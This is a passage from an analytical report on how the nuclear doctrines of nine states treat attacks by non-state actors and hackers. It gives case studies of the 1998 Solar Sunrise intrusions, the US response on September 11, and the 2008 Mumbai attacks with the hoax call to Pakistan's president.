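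Colby's office is also reviewing the secret guidance for nuclear planners. Liang (2026), in *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push*, reports that the review will recommend more options for limited nuclear strikes, which probably means more short-range, low-yield weapons. Officials have discussed these weapons with Russia and China in mind. But a smaller weapon would also weaken one practical objection to a nuclear strike on a militant base, that the explosion would be far too large for the target.

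### Russia

President Putin approved Russia's current nuclear deterrence principles in November 2024. The official English text, *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (Russian Foreign Ministry, 2024), defines a potential adversary as a state or a military coalition. Russia also aims its deterrence at states that provide territory, airspace, waters or resources for aggression against it. It considers an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's participation or support to be a joint attack by both.

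Russia's nuclear deterrence principles don't list armed groups or hackers among the adversaries. Read strictly, they give no basis for a nuclear response to an attacker that no government commands. In one general clause, Russia reserves the right to respond to the use of nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction against it, without saying who must have used them. The more detailed list that follows, however, specifies "an adversary".

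That list includes actions by an adversary against critical state or military infrastructure if the damage would disrupt the response of Russia's nuclear forces. The clause does not limit the means of attack, so it would cover a cyberattack. The principles require "reliable data" on missile launches and mass take-offs of aircraft or drones, but the infrastructure clause sets no standard of evidence for the damage or for who caused it. The text would not cover a non-state hacker who disabled part of the command network, but Russian leaders could invoke it if they mistook the hacker for an American unit.

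In 2024, Russia also lowered its threshold for using nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack. The 2020 doctrine required a threat to "the very existence of the state", according to Arms Control Today's *Russia Revises Nuclear Use Doctrine*, and the new one requires a "critical threat" to sovereignty or territorial integrity. Meeting a condition permits nuclear use but does not commit Russia to it. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon in response when Ukrainian drones struck its nuclear-capable bombers in June 2025.

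### Britain and France

Britain's Integrated Review of 2021 repeated a promise much like the American one, not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the NPT. It reserved the right to review the promise because of chemical and biological weapons, or "emerging technologies that could have a comparable impact". The government would have to withdraw the promise before using nuclear weapons against such a state, so the clause is weaker than the threat to answer cyberattacks with nuclear weapons that press reports described. The Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 announced no replacement for the clause. Britain would still consider nuclear use only in extreme circumstances of self-defence, including the defence of its NATO allies, and it deliberately does not say when, how or on what scale.

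Britain's 2006 white paper on the future of its deterrent accepted that British nuclear weapons were not designed to deter non-state actors. It warned that any state that assisted a nuclear attack on Britain's vital interests could expect a proportionate response, whether the warhead was delivered by missile or by terrorists the state sponsored.

President Jacques Chirac had gone further in a January 2006 speech at the Île Longue submarine base in Brittany. He warned that leaders of states who used terrorist means against France, or who considered using weapons of mass destruction, risked a firm response, which could be conventional but "could also be of a different kind." This threat was broader than the British or American ones because it did not require the terrorist attack to be nuclear. Chirac directed it at the sponsors of terrorism, and said that nuclear deterrence was not meant for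 fanatical terrorists themselves.

President Emmanuel Macron's speeches have focused on states. In 2020 he warned that French nuclear forces could do unacceptable damage to the centres of power of any state whose leader threatened France's vital interests. In March 2026, at Île Longue, he announced more warheads and a larger role for European allies, but said the French president alone would still decide whether to use nuclear weapons. France doesn't define its vital interests, so an attack by a state-sponsored group could count as a threat to them.

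### The other five

India has had a policy of no first use since 2003, but it permits nuclear retaliation for a chemical or biological attack (Sood, 2026, *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*). The government's 2003 statement covers a "major attack" with such weapons on India or its forces anywhere, and it doesn't require the attacker to be a state. If a militant group released a pathogen in Delhi, the wording would permit nuclear retaliation, and Indian leaders would have to choose a target. A bombing, hijacking or hack would not meet the condition, however many people it killed.

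Pakistan has no comparable public text. Sood describes its policy as "full spectrum deterrence", which covers conventional as well as nuclear threats and relies on ambiguity to offset India's larger army. Khalid Kidwai, who ran the country's nuclear planning staff, gave the most specific account to two Italian physicists in 2002. He listed four conditions for nuclear use: India takes much of Pakistan's territory, destroys much of its army or air force, strangles its economy, or causes political destabilisation or large-scale internal subversion. Under the last condition, a bad enough insurgency could count as an Indian attack, because Pakistan accuses India of backing separatist militants in Balochistan.

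China has the strictest policy. It promises not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances, which rules out a nuclear reply to a cyberattack or a pathogen. China is adding more missiles that can launch quickly and moving towards early warning, but Sood finds no official sign that the policy has changed. A no-first-use promise does not protect against a false warning, though, because a leader who believes that enemy missiles are on the way thinks the other side has already struck first.

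Israel does not confirm that it has nuclear weapons and so publishes no conditions for using them. North Korea passed a law in 2022 that permits nuclear use if "hostile forces" attack its leadership or nuclear command, even with non-nuclear weapons, or if such an attack seems imminent. The law also orders an automatic strike if an attack endangers the command system. Of all the published rules, this is the most dangerous if an unidentified hacker attacks, because it leaves the least time to identify the attacker.

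| State and text | Trigger | Possible target | Cyber attack | Left vague |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2018 wording | Extreme circumstances, including a terrorist nuclear attack | Unnamed, but NPT members in good standing are exempt | Possible, if it does enough damage | How much damage is enough |
| Russia, 2024 | Use of weapons of mass destruction, critical conventional threat, disruption of nuclear response | States and coalitions | Possible, if it disrupts nuclear forces | Scale, time and place |
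| Britain, 2021 and 2025 | Extreme circumstances of self-defence | States, including those that help nuclear terrorists | A reason to review its promise | When, how and on what scale |
| France, speeches of 2006 to 2026 | Attack on vital interests | States, including sponsors of terrorism | Possible | Which interests are vital |
| India, 2003 | Nuclear attack, or major biological or chemical attack | The attacker | No | Whether the attacker must be a state |
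| Pakistan, no full text | Wide range of Indian threats | India | Possible, as part of subversion | Almost everything |
| China, no first use | Nuclear attack | The nuclear attacker | No | Whether a terrorist bomb counts |
| Israel, no text | None published | None published | Unknown | Everything |
| North Korea, 2022 law | Attack on the state, its leaders or nuclear command, even if only imminent | "Hostile forces" | Possible | Who counts as hostile |

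None of these governments has said how it would treat an attack that an AI system carried out without anyone ordering it. Britain's phrase about emerging technologies comes closest, but it concerns a promise made to states.

### Why the threats are for hosts and sponsors

A threat can deter only an adversary that can receive it, has something to lose, and believes it will be spared if it holds back. A militant group may offer few targets beyond some camps and rented flats, and a rogue AI may offer none. A militant group's members may also be willing to die, and its leaders may want retaliation because it brings recruits. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review assumed that violent extremists would use a nuclear weapon if they got one.

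Governments have capitals, armies and a wish to stay in power, so the threats go to them. A little algebra shows when such a threat should work. Suppose that a government would gain G by helping a group, and that punishment would cost it L. If it helps, it suffers the punishment with probability p. If it refuses, it may still suffer with probability r, because the group attacks anyway and the victim blames the wrong state. Helping then yields G − pL, and refusing yields −rL. The government refuses only if

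(p − r) × L > G

In this illustration, L is 100, G is 20 and p is 0.5. If an innocent government runs a 0.1 risk of punishment, the left side is 40, which exceeds G, so the threat works. If the victim tends to bomb the usual suspect whatever the evidence, r might be 0.4. The left side then falls to 10, and the threat no longer deters the usual suspect from helping the group. The punishment is as severe as before, but staying innocent lowers the risk of it only from 0.5 to 0.4.

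This is why both American reviews stress nuclear forensics, the science of tracing bomb material to its source. Forensics raises p and lowers r. There is no equally good way to trace malware or AI agents.

Poor attribution can weaken even a nuclear threat. A very large L could outweigh a small gap between p and r if p stayed the same, but p depends on L. A president might bomb an airfield on fairly good evidence but would want to be nearly certain before destroying a city, and the sponsor knows this. Some hosts also have no control over the group on their territory, so no threat can make them restrain it.

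### Clear or vague thresholds

American officials have long defended vagueness about when they would use nuclear weapons. The 2018 Nuclear Posture Review kept "some ambiguity" about what would bring a nuclear response, and Russia lists uncertainty about scale, time and place among its principles of deterrence. When the Obama administration narrowed its policy in 2010, Senator Lamar Alexander preferred the old ambiguity, under which Washington had not ruled out nuclear use against any state. The usual reasoning is that an enemy who knows the exact threshold can do anything just short of it, and that no government can list every possible catastrophe in advance. Vagueness may also make it harder for a third party to start a war by faking an attack, because it would not know exactly what kind of attack would bring a nuclear response.

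Scott Sagan made the best-known case against vague nuclear threats in *The Commitment Trap* (2000). American officials had hinted at nuclear retaliation to deter Iraq and others from using chemical or biological weapons. Sagan argued that the hints might deter some attacks, but could make nuclear use more likely if deterrence failed, because the president would feel pressure to carry out the threat to protect America's reputation. Deterrence is most likely to fail against non-state actors, since they are the least likely to care about the threat.

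Vague wording is meant to make adversaries cautious, but it could also make them act faster in a crisis. If hackers black out an American city during a confrontation with China, Chinese leaders have to guess whether the United States considers this an extreme circumstance. If they think it might, they have more reason to fear an American strike and to put their own forces on alert.

The case against ambiguous nuclear doctrine looks stronger for attacks by non-state actors than for attacks by states. The group pays no attention to doctrine, and its host state most needs assurance that it will be safe if it refuses to help, which an ambiguous doctrine provides poorly. Nuclear powers could stay ambiguous about each other and still promise not to use nuclear weapons over a non-state attack unless a government knowingly took part, but none has made that promise.

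### Whether the public would object

Even where doctrine permits nuclear use, a leader might expect public revulsion. Some scholars believe there is a nuclear taboo, meaning that people reject nuclear weapons as wrong whatever their military advantage. Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested this in *Atomic Aversion* (2013) with a scenario about a non-state actor.

Researchers gave a sample of Americans an invented news story in which Al Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon at a laboratory in Syria. The United States could attack the laboratory with conventional or nuclear missiles, and the story gave similar estimates of civilian deaths for both. The researchers varied only the conventional strike's chance of success between groups of respondents, and kept the nuclear strike's chance at 90 per cent.

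| Chance that the conventional strike succeeds | Respondents who preferred the nuclear strike |
|---|---|
| 90 per cent | 19 per cent |
| 70 per cent | 39 per cent |
| 45 per cent | 51 per cent |

Almost a fifth of respondents chose nuclear weapons when they offered no advantage, and about half did when they doubled the chance of success. The authors concluded that most Americans judge nuclear weapons by their results and have no firm taboo against using them. But nearly half of those in the last row still preferred the conventional strike, although it would probably fail and leave Al Qaeda with a bomb, which suggests that some aversion remained.

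Later work mostly confirmed that public support for a nuclear strike is easy to produce in a survey. In *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a war in which a nuclear strike on an Iranian city would spare 20,000 American soldiers. Close to 60 per cent approved of the strike, even when told it would kill 2 million Iranian civilians. *Kettles of Hawks* (2022), which the two wrote with Janina Dill, extended the research to Britain, France and Israel and found that Americans were not unusual.

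However, the answers depend on what people are thinking about. In *Still Taboo?* (2021), Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found less support for a nuclear strike among people who had read a vivid account of what the weapons do to their victims. The public also doesn't decide whether to launch a strike. In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), Reid Pauly studied records of American war games from the Cold War and found that the officials and experts who played them were reluctant to use nuclear weapons, even when they had reasons to in the game.

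The Al Qaeda scenario is also easier than a real decision would be. Respondents knew who the enemy was, where the laboratory was and how likely each strike was to work. They were preventing an attack, whereas a leader responding to one may have only a suspected sponsor and no laboratory to hit. The experiment is good evidence that American voters would not necessarily stop a president from ordering a nuclear reply, but poor evidence about whether they would want one against a government that might be innocent.

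## The United States in 1998 and 2001: a hacking case and the September 11 attacks

Respondents in the Al Qaeda survey knew who the enemy was, but American officials have twice had to work that out at a tense moment. In February 1998, intruders entered military computer networks, and in September 2001, hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people. Some officials wrongly suspected Iraq both times.

### Three weeks to find three teenagers

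In early 1998 the United States was preparing to attack Iraq, which had shut UN weapons inspectors out of several sites. By February 6 Washington had sent about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Gulf. Meanwhile someone was breaking into unclassified military computers. The Air Force alerted the FBI on February 3, according to *SOLAR SUNRISE* (1998), an FBI summary that uses the investigation's code name as its title. By late February investigators knew of at least 11 compromised systems and had found successful or attempted intrusions at bases from Maryland to Okinawa.

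The timing of the intrusions and the choice of military targets suggested that Iraq was responsible. Investigators then found that the intruders had passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of the few gateways into Iraq. The FBI's *SOLAR SUNRISE COMPUTER INTRUSION* (1998), a February 18 memo to its field offices, reported that the scale and timing of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Defense Department.

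A week later John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, publicly described the intrusion as "the most organized and systematic attack" on the Pentagon's networks so far. He added that the intruders had not reached any classified network, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Says Its Computers Hit by Hackers* (1998). But the CIA director, George Tenet, later told senators that they had got into logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needs to send forces abroad.

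After about three weeks, investigators found that the culprits were two teenagers in Cloverdale, California, and an older Israeli teenager, Ehud Tenenbaum, who was guiding them. They had exploited a flaw that specialists had known about for roughly a year. They had hidden their location by connecting through a chain of other people's computers, so the Emirates connection was not evidence of who they were.

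The search was slow partly because investigators needed either the owner's cooperation or a court order for each computer in the chain. Harvard handed over its records on February 13. One private owner stopped his machine from deleting its logs after learning that someone had used it to enter military systems. These details come from records published by the National Security Archive, which describe software patches, interviews and legal requests, but no counterattack on Iraq. The FBI classified the investigation as secret. Kozaryn (1998) wrote in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a Pentagon news story from March, that officials had faced the question of whether this was the work of ordinary hackers or "a true cyber attack by the Iraqis".

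The strikes on Iraq did not happen that month because Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, reached an agreement on inspections in Baghdad on February 23. American leaders therefore never had to deal with the intrusions during a bombing campaign, when the case for blaming Iraq would have looked stronger and investigators might have had less time.

### The morning of September 11

The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry, reconstructed the government's response from logs, recordings and interviews. Times are US Eastern, and those from the military's conference call may be off by three minutes.

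| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:46 | An airliner hits the World Trade Center, and most federal agencies learn of it from CNN |
| 9:05 | In a Florida classroom, an aide tells President Bush that a second aircraft has hit |
| 9:37 | A third aircraft hits the Pentagon |
| 9:46 | Staff on the military's conference call are still looking for the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld |
| 9:54 | Air Force One takes off with no fixed destination |
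| 9:59 | The White House asks for measures to keep the government running if its leaders die |
| 10:03 | The fourth hijacked aircraft crashes in Pennsylvania |
| Shortly before 10:30 | Rumsfeld joins the conference call |
| 10:43 | Officers announce Rumsfeld's order to go to DEFCON 3 |
| 10:45 | They tell participants to hold off, then reinstate the order a minute later |
| 11:15 | Rumsfeld briefs Bush on the decision |
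| 3:15 pm | Bush meets his advisers by secure video from a base in Nebraska |

Rumsfeld had gone to the Pentagon car park to help the rescuers, and for a time Bush could not reach him. Bush's line to Vice President Dick Cheney, who was in the shelter under the White House, kept cutting out. At one point Bush resorted to an unsecured line, according to The Telegraph's *Condoleezza Rice 'ordered Bush to stay out of Washington' after 9/11*.

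Rumsfeld joined the call almost an hour after the strike on the Pentagon. On Blair's timetable, a Russian missile fired at 9:37 would have landed about twenty minutes before he joined. A nuclear order might still have succeeded, because the president can give one without the defence secretary, and his military aide on Air Force One was on the same call. But Blair's timetable depends on officials assembling the president's advisers within minutes, which they couldn't do on September 11.

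The same morning also gave an example of how leaders decide when they think they have only a minute or two. Between 10:10 and 10:15 an aide told Cheney that a hijacked aircraft was 80 miles from Washington, and Cheney authorised fighters to engage it, but it had already crashed. At about 10:30 people in the shelter heard that another hijacked aircraft was five to ten miles away. Cheney again authorised fighters to engage it, but it was a medical helicopter. The 9/11 Commission found that the officers controlling the fighters over Washington and New York did not pass the order on, because they were unsure how the pilots should carry it out.

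### The alert and the call to Moscow

DEFCON, short for defence condition, is a five-step scale of American military readiness on which 5 is normal and 1 is the highest. The United States went to level 3 in 1973, during the Arab-Israeli war, partly as a warning to the Soviet Union. When it next went to level 3, in 2001, there was a risk that Russia would interpret the alert as a warning too.

Accounts differ on who gave the order. In the Miller Center's *You're authorized to go to DEFCON 3*, Ari Fleischer, the president's press secretary, who was in the cabin of Air Force One, remembers Bush authorising the alert. In his memoir, quoted by 911plus, Bush writes that he approved a decision Rumsfeld had made. The timings in the table come from the notes to the 9/11 Commission's *Wartime* chapter, which draw on a transcript of the call, better evidence than anyone's memory. On that evidence, Rumsfeld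 checked the Pentagon's rules, concluded that he had the authority, and raised the readiness of American forces worldwide about half an hour before he briefed the president. Cheney had asked Rumsfeld to consult Bush first, which probably explains the brief order to hold off.

Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, called President Putin from the shelter because she didn't want Russian forces to respond to the American alert. In *9/11*, an interview for the twentieth anniversary, she recalled that he answered, "Our forces are coming down, and we've canceled all exercises." She remembers thinking that the Cold War was really over.

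The exercises included a drill of Russia's strategic nuclear forces, planned for September 12. Sergei Ivanov, then the defence minister, said in a 2015 documentary that he had suggested cancelling it and that Putin had agreed, saying there was "No need to make the Americans nervous" (Sputnik International's *Looking Through 15 Years of Power* (2015)). *9-11*, a blog post on the record of that day, describes an exercise, probably the same one, as Russia's first live firing of air-launched cruise missiles since the Soviet collapse, and adds that Washington needed to ask Moscow to call it off. Whose idea the cancellation was is therefore unclear, and a Russian state outlet reporting on a film about Putin had reason to give him the credit. Rice's account does support the claim that Russia cancelled the drill.

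Russia lowered its forces' readiness while American forces were raising theirs, although Schelling had expected each side to avoid relaxing first. This step and the cancellation of a missile drill were better evidence of Russia's intentions than Putin's "don't worry". Cancelling the drill also meant that American officers, who had just spent a morning chasing false reports, did not have to judge whether Russian missile launches on their screens were only practice.

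J.D. Crouch, a senior Pentagon official, recalled at an anniversary event that he was in the Kremlin during the September 11 attacks and that the Russians helped his party get to the airport (Rev's *Bush and Rice Remember 9/11* (2026)).

### Twenty-six days to choose a target

Decisions about retaliation took much longer. According to Rice, Tenet reported at the afternoon video meeting that the CIA was still assessing who was responsible but that the early signs pointed to al Qaeda. The United States began bombing Afghanistan on October 7. The delay reflected the need for military preparation as well as caution. General Tommy Franks, who commanded American forces in the region, said the military had no ready-made plan for eliminating al Qaeda in Afghanistan, and Rumsfeld warned that major strikes could take up to 60 days to assemble.

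Afghanistan's Taliban government, which sheltered al Qaeda, had no nuclear weapons. But Pakistan did, and American officials treated it as a potential target because of its close ties to the Taliban. On September 13 Bush's senior advisers concluded that if Pakistan refused to help, it too would be at risk. Deputy Secretary of State Richard Armitage gave Pakistani officials seven demands, including access to airspace and bases, an end to fuel shipments to the Taliban, and a break with the Taliban if they kept sheltering Osama bin Laden. Pakistani President Pervez Musharraf agreed to all seven the same day.

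This was the closest the crisis came to escalating retaliation against a nuclear power, and it ended within hours because Musharraf gave in. Nobody knows what the United States would have done if he had refused.

Officials also suspected Iraq. According to notes taken on the afternoon of the attacks, Rumsfeld's instinct was to hit Saddam Hussein as well as bin Laden. Richard Clarke, the White House counterterrorism chief, says Bush told him the next evening to see whether Saddam was involved, though Bush disputed the details. Clarke's office reported on September 18 that it had found no "compelling case" that Iraq had planned or carried out the attacks.

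Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, argued in a memo of September 17 that even a 10 per cent chance of Saddam's involvement would justify giving maximum priority to eliminating that threat, and he thought the odds were far higher. A small chance of a catastrophe can matter more than a large chance of a minor loss, but his argument would be dangerous as a rule for retaliation. If a government attacked every suspect to which it gave a 10 per cent chance of guilt, and its estimates were accurate, nine of every ten countries it attacked would be innocent. Those countries would also have little reason to stay innocent, and any with nuclear weapons could use them in response.

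Bush decided not to attack Iraq in that first round of military action. The 9/11 Commission reports that he still wanted plans ready in case investigators found that Iraq had taken part in the September 11 attacks. Waiting carried little risk, since Iraq could not disarm the United States while the CIA and FBI investigated.

### The "papers" on a nuclear option

In August 2015 Michael Steiner, who had advised the German chancellor Gerhard Schröder at the time of the attacks, told the magazine *Der Spiegel* that Washington had considered using nuclear weapons in Afghanistan. He said that "the papers were written" (The Express Tribune's *US considered nuking Afghanistan after 9/11*, 2015) and that the Americans "had really played through all possibilities" (The Citizen's *German Diplomat Says U.S Considered Nuking Afghanistan After 9/11*). Schröder had feared that the Bush administration, sitting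 in a bunker, would overreact in the initial shock.

Some of the coverage went further than Steiner did. Pakistan Today's *Nuclear War in Afghanistan Was an Option for US* opens by calling the United States "ready" to use nuclear weapons, which is much stronger than Steiner's claim that somebody had written papers. He was a well-placed foreign official, but he was speaking fourteen years later, and his quoted remarks don't show whether he had seen the papers himself, who wrote them, or whether they reached Bush.

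People were discussing the use of nuclear weapons at the time. By September 28, Millar (2001) had argued in *Fuel for the Fire* against using tactical nuclear weapons on terrorists, warning that even low-yield weapons designed to explode underground could kill enormous numbers of civilians. The 9/11 Commission's long account of the planning meetings covers air strikes, CIA teams and ground troops but no nuclear option, though a public report might leave one out. Steiner's memory is reasonable evidence that someone put a nuclear option on paper, which is ordinary for military planners, but very weak evidence that Bush came close to choosing one.

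A nuclear weapon would also have been of little use. Rumsfeld complained on the first afternoon about striking empty training sites, and a nuclear strike would not have solved that problem. Within about two months of the first strikes, several hundred CIA officers and special forces soldiers, with air power and Afghan militias, had driven the Taliban from every major city.

### What would have made either attack more dangerous

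The teenagers behind the 1998 intrusions killed nobody, so a nuclear reply was never a possibility. The danger was that officials suspected the wrong culprit, Iraq, whose lack of nuclear weapons limited how far the mistake could escalate. If the intrusions had been traced to a Chinese provider while American and Chinese ships were facing each other near Taiwan, officials would have found it much harder to wait through the same three weeks of uncertainty. The targets also mattered, because officials could work around a suspect payroll or supply system but could not have been as patient if the intruders had entered a warning network.

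September 11 came closer to threatening nuclear forces, although the hijackers were not aiming at them. The attack damaged the military's headquarters, and the president was in the air with unreliable telephones. Fleischer says the crew flew a zigzag course at high altitude, part of an old drill for a Soviet strike on the country's leaders. In the earlier calculation of when a leader gains by striking first, all this would raise D, the extra damage from going second. The increase had almost no effect on the result because q, the chance of a Russian attack, was close to zero before the call to Putin and even lower after it.

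Each government also had to worry about what the other believed. Schelling's "multiplier", by which each side's fear increases the other's, worked in reverse in 2001. Rice's explanation gave the Russians less reason to fear the American alert, and their lower readiness gave the Americans less reason to keep watching Russia. This depended on a fairly friendly relationship and on Putin answering the telephone. The conversation would have been harder in October 1962, and it would be harder today.

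### How often investigators trace an attack

Investigators found the right culprit in both cases, but two cases are a small sample. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2013), examines whether a government could give terrorists a nuclear weapon and stay anonymous, a fear that had helped justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. There were no cases of nuclear terrorism to study, so Lieber and Press took more than 18,000 attacks between 1998 and 2008 from the Global Terrorism Database and counted how often investigators had identified the perpetrators.

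| Attacks | Share traced to a perpetrator |
|---|---|
| Up to 4 deaths, worldwide | 40 per cent |
| More than 100 deaths, worldwide | 73 per cent |
| 10 or more deaths, in the United States or a major ally | 97 per cent |

The rate rises with the death toll because victims search harder after worse attacks. The 97 per cent figure represents 36 of 37 cases (Lieber and Press, 2013, *The Sham of All Fears*). With so few cases, the usual statistical margin of error extends down to about 86 per cent, which is still high. According to the Belfer Center's *States Will Not Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists*, identifying those responsible depends mostly on intercepted calls, informers and tips from allies, and much less on forensic analysis of bomb material. Suspects may also help. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's afraid of nuclear terrorism?* (2013) notes that Iran and Pakistan gave the United States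 intelligence after September 11.

Lieber and Press expect the next step, finding a terrorist group's state sponsor, to be easy after a nuclear attack, because most groups have at most one or two, and the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make one was Pakistan. They conclude that a government would be as reluctant to give terrorists a bomb as to use one itself.

This is persuasive about a deliberate handover, but less so about theft. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of "Nuclear Handoff," But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) considers terrorists more likely to steal material and build a bomb themselves. Leah (2013) points out in *Article Review 25* that the source could also be an individual, such as the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan. When a reader asked about a state's semi-independent security services,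 Press replied that no sane leader would bet on his enemies accepting the excuse that a rogue commander had stolen the bomb.

Press is probably right that the victim's leaders wouldn't accept a claim of theft. That helps deter governments from arranging an attack, but it also puts innocent governments at risk. If thieves really had taken the material from Pakistan, few people in the victim's capital would believe the Pakistani government when it truthfully said so. Investigators could correctly trace the bomb to Pakistan, and leaders could still punish a government that had not ordered the attack.

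The rates are also less reassuring for cyberattacks. A Joint Chiefs of Staff briefing that covered the 1998 intrusions and an exercise held the year before called attributing cyberattacks "very difficult". Terrorists often claim their attacks, and even when they don't, they leave bodies, vehicles and phone records. An intruder may leave only a trail through other people's computers, and the suspects can range from governments to teenagers. The Pentagon did identify its intruders in 1998, although nobody had died, so a serious enough intrusion can attract the same effort as a bombing. But the percentages measure only whether investigators identified an attacker, not how long it took. In 1998, investigators needed about three weeks to catch amateurs who were using a well-known flaw.

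## Mumbai, 2008: a militant attack and a hoax call to Pakistan's president

Indian leaders have rarely taken as long as three weeks to name a suspect after a militant attack. They usually blame Pakistan, where several of the groups that attack India are based. Both countries have openly had nuclear weapons since 1998. The crises that follow these attacks fit a pattern that began on December 13, 2001, when gunmen attacked the Indian parliament in New Delhi.

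India demanded that Pakistan hand over suspects and end militancy on its soil, and mobilised nearly 800,000 troops. Yusuf and Zeb (2026), in *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia*, note that Pakistan's peacetime bases are close to the border and that its forces were in place before India had finished moving. The standoff lasted ten months and involved almost a million troops on the two sides, according to the American analyst Krepon in *Terrorism in India*. India planned a commando raid in January 2002 but called it off. On May 14 militants killed 31 people at Kaluchak in Jammu, including soldiers and their relatives, and many observers expected war. India pulled its troops back in October without having fought.

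The two governments barely spoke during those months. India had recalled its ambassador and the military hotline was idle, so the United States carried messages and pressed both sides to hold back. Pakistan cracked down on some militant groups, which gave India a way to back down. The United States was also unsure what was happening. According to Rediff (2011), Condoleezza Rice wrote in her memoir that in December 2001 the CIA was telling the White House that India was heading to war, while the Pentagon concluded that it wasn't.

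Both countries also sent nuclear signals. India moved nuclear-capable missiles to its western border, and in late May 2002 Pakistan tested three types of nuclear-capable missile within four days. Yusuf and Zeb regard the Pakistani tests as "noise" meant to get Washington's attention. Both countries would have to take several preparatory steps before they could use a nuclear weapon, and there is no public evidence that Pakistan began them. Moeed Yusuf later served as Pakistan's national security adviser, so he has reason to present his country as responsible. But Sood, writing from the Indian side, also finds that leaders in both countries have shown more nuclear restraint than people usually recognise. On January 1, 2002, during the mobilisation, the two governments exchanged their annual lists of nuclear sites as usual.

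### Ten gunmen and a false name

On the evening of November 26, 2008, ten gunmen landed in Mumbai by rubber boat and attacked two luxury hotels, the main railway station, a café and a Jewish centre. They killed 166 people over three days. Most of their technology was ordinary. The Congressional Research Service's *Terrorist Attacks in Mumbai, India, and Implications for U.S. Interests* (2008) lists satellite phones, GPS handsets, internet calling and high-resolution satellite photographs. Handlers in Pakistan watched the siege on television and directed the gunmen based on what they saw.

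The attackers also tried a false flag. An email to Indian news outlets claimed the attack for the "Deccan Mujahideen", a group that experts did not recognise and some guessed was Indian. By that Sunday, an Indian journalist had reported that the email came from a computer in Pakistan. *The Unfinished Crisis* (Nayak and Krepon, 2012), a study based on interviews with American officials, describes stronger evidence. India had intercepted orders to the gunmen from Zaki-ur-Rehman Lakhvi, a commander of the Pakistani militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba. Police had also captured one gunman, who described his recruitment and training in Pakistan.

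Identifying a sponsor was harder. Lashkar-e-Taiba had long-standing ties to Pakistan's military intelligence service, the ISI. American officials soon learned that the ISI had known of the preparations, but they did not know whether anyone senior had directed them. Shivshankar Menon, then the top official in India's foreign ministry, calls the ISI "clearly complicit". The Indian diplomat Bisaria, in *Massacre in Mumbai*, agrees that it connived with the militants, but says that Pakistan's civilian leaders knew nothing and that nobody could prove the army's leaders were involved.

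### A call on Friday night

Late on Friday, November 28, while gunmen were still in the Taj hotel, someone telephoned the office of Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, said he was India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, and was put through by Zardari's staff. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn, which broke the story a week later, reported that the caller ignored Zardari's conciliatory words and threatened military action unless Pakistan acted immediately against the people behind the attack. American officials heard a more alarming version, that India would go to war the next day, but neither account cites a recording of the call.

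Pakistan's prime minister hurried back to the capital, and fighter jets patrolled with live ammunition. Security officials told reporters that the next 24 to 48 hours were critical and that Pakistan might move tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian border. A diplomat confirmed the story to Reuters, which reported that the air force was on its "highest alert" for 24 hours. None of these accounts mentions any change in Pakistan's nuclear forces.

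Mukherjee did make a real call to Pakistan's foreign minister, Shah Mahmood Qureshi, who was visiting India, to complain about the attack. In Bisaria's account, Mukherjee sounded furious and told Qureshi to leave the country, which would explain why a Pakistani aircraft fetched him before sunrise. Dawn treats that flight as a reaction to the hoax. Bisaria dates the real call to November 27, but Mukherjee himself put it on the evening of the 28th. If Mukherjee is right, Pakistan's leaders heard from the real minister and the impostor on the same night, and the hoax threat would have seemed consistent with the real call.

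Rice, by now secretary of state, couldn't reach Mukherjee and began to fear that he was avoiding her because India was preparing for war. When he finally called back from his constituency, he asked whether he would be outside New Delhi if India were about to start a war. According to her memoir, quoted in NDTV's *Post 26/11, Condoleezza panicked when she couldn't reach Pranab*, he blamed Qureshi for misreading their real conversation, in which Mukherjee had said Pakistan was "leaving us no choice but to go to war". An Indian official told the Americans that Mukherjee had made no threats in that call. Rice's account suggests that Pakistan had some cause for alarm that night even without the hoax call.

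Dawn reports that calm began to return by late Saturday evening, about 24 hours after the hoax. Officials took much longer to agree on what had happened.

| Date | Statements about the call |
|---|---|
| November 29 | Zardari complains about it to an Indian television presenter, and Mukherjee tells the presenter he never rang |
| About November 30 | Zardari tells the presenter "it wasn't a hoax" |
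| December 1 | An Indian foreign ministry official tells the US embassy that the call took place, and India's national security adviser denies it later that day |
| December 4 | The embassy reports to Washington that Mukherjee did not make the call |
| December 6 | Pakistan's information minister says staff verified the call and traced it to an Indian foreign ministry number |
| December 7 | Mukherjee publicly denies making the call |
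| November 2009 | Dawn names a Pakistani prisoner as the caller |

The presenter was Karan Thapar, who describes his part in Dawn's *WikiLeaks and me* (2011). Zardari had rung him at about three on the Saturday afternoon to ask whether an interview had gone well, and mentioned the threat only at the end of the call. This suggests that Zardari was calmer than the air force, since someone who expected an attack within hours would be unlikely to leave it until last. India's ambassador in Islamabad then sent a denial through Thapar, asking him to ring Zardari back and assure him that the call was a fake.

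The Indian official's mistake was innocent, according to U.S. Embassy New Delhi's cable *Mumbai Terror Attacks* (2008). The embassy suspected that she knew Mukherjee's office had prepared notes in case Zardari telephoned, and that she wrongly inferred from this that the two had spoken. For a few hours, India's foreign ministry was confirming the hoax call as genuine.

### The prisoner with a mobile phone

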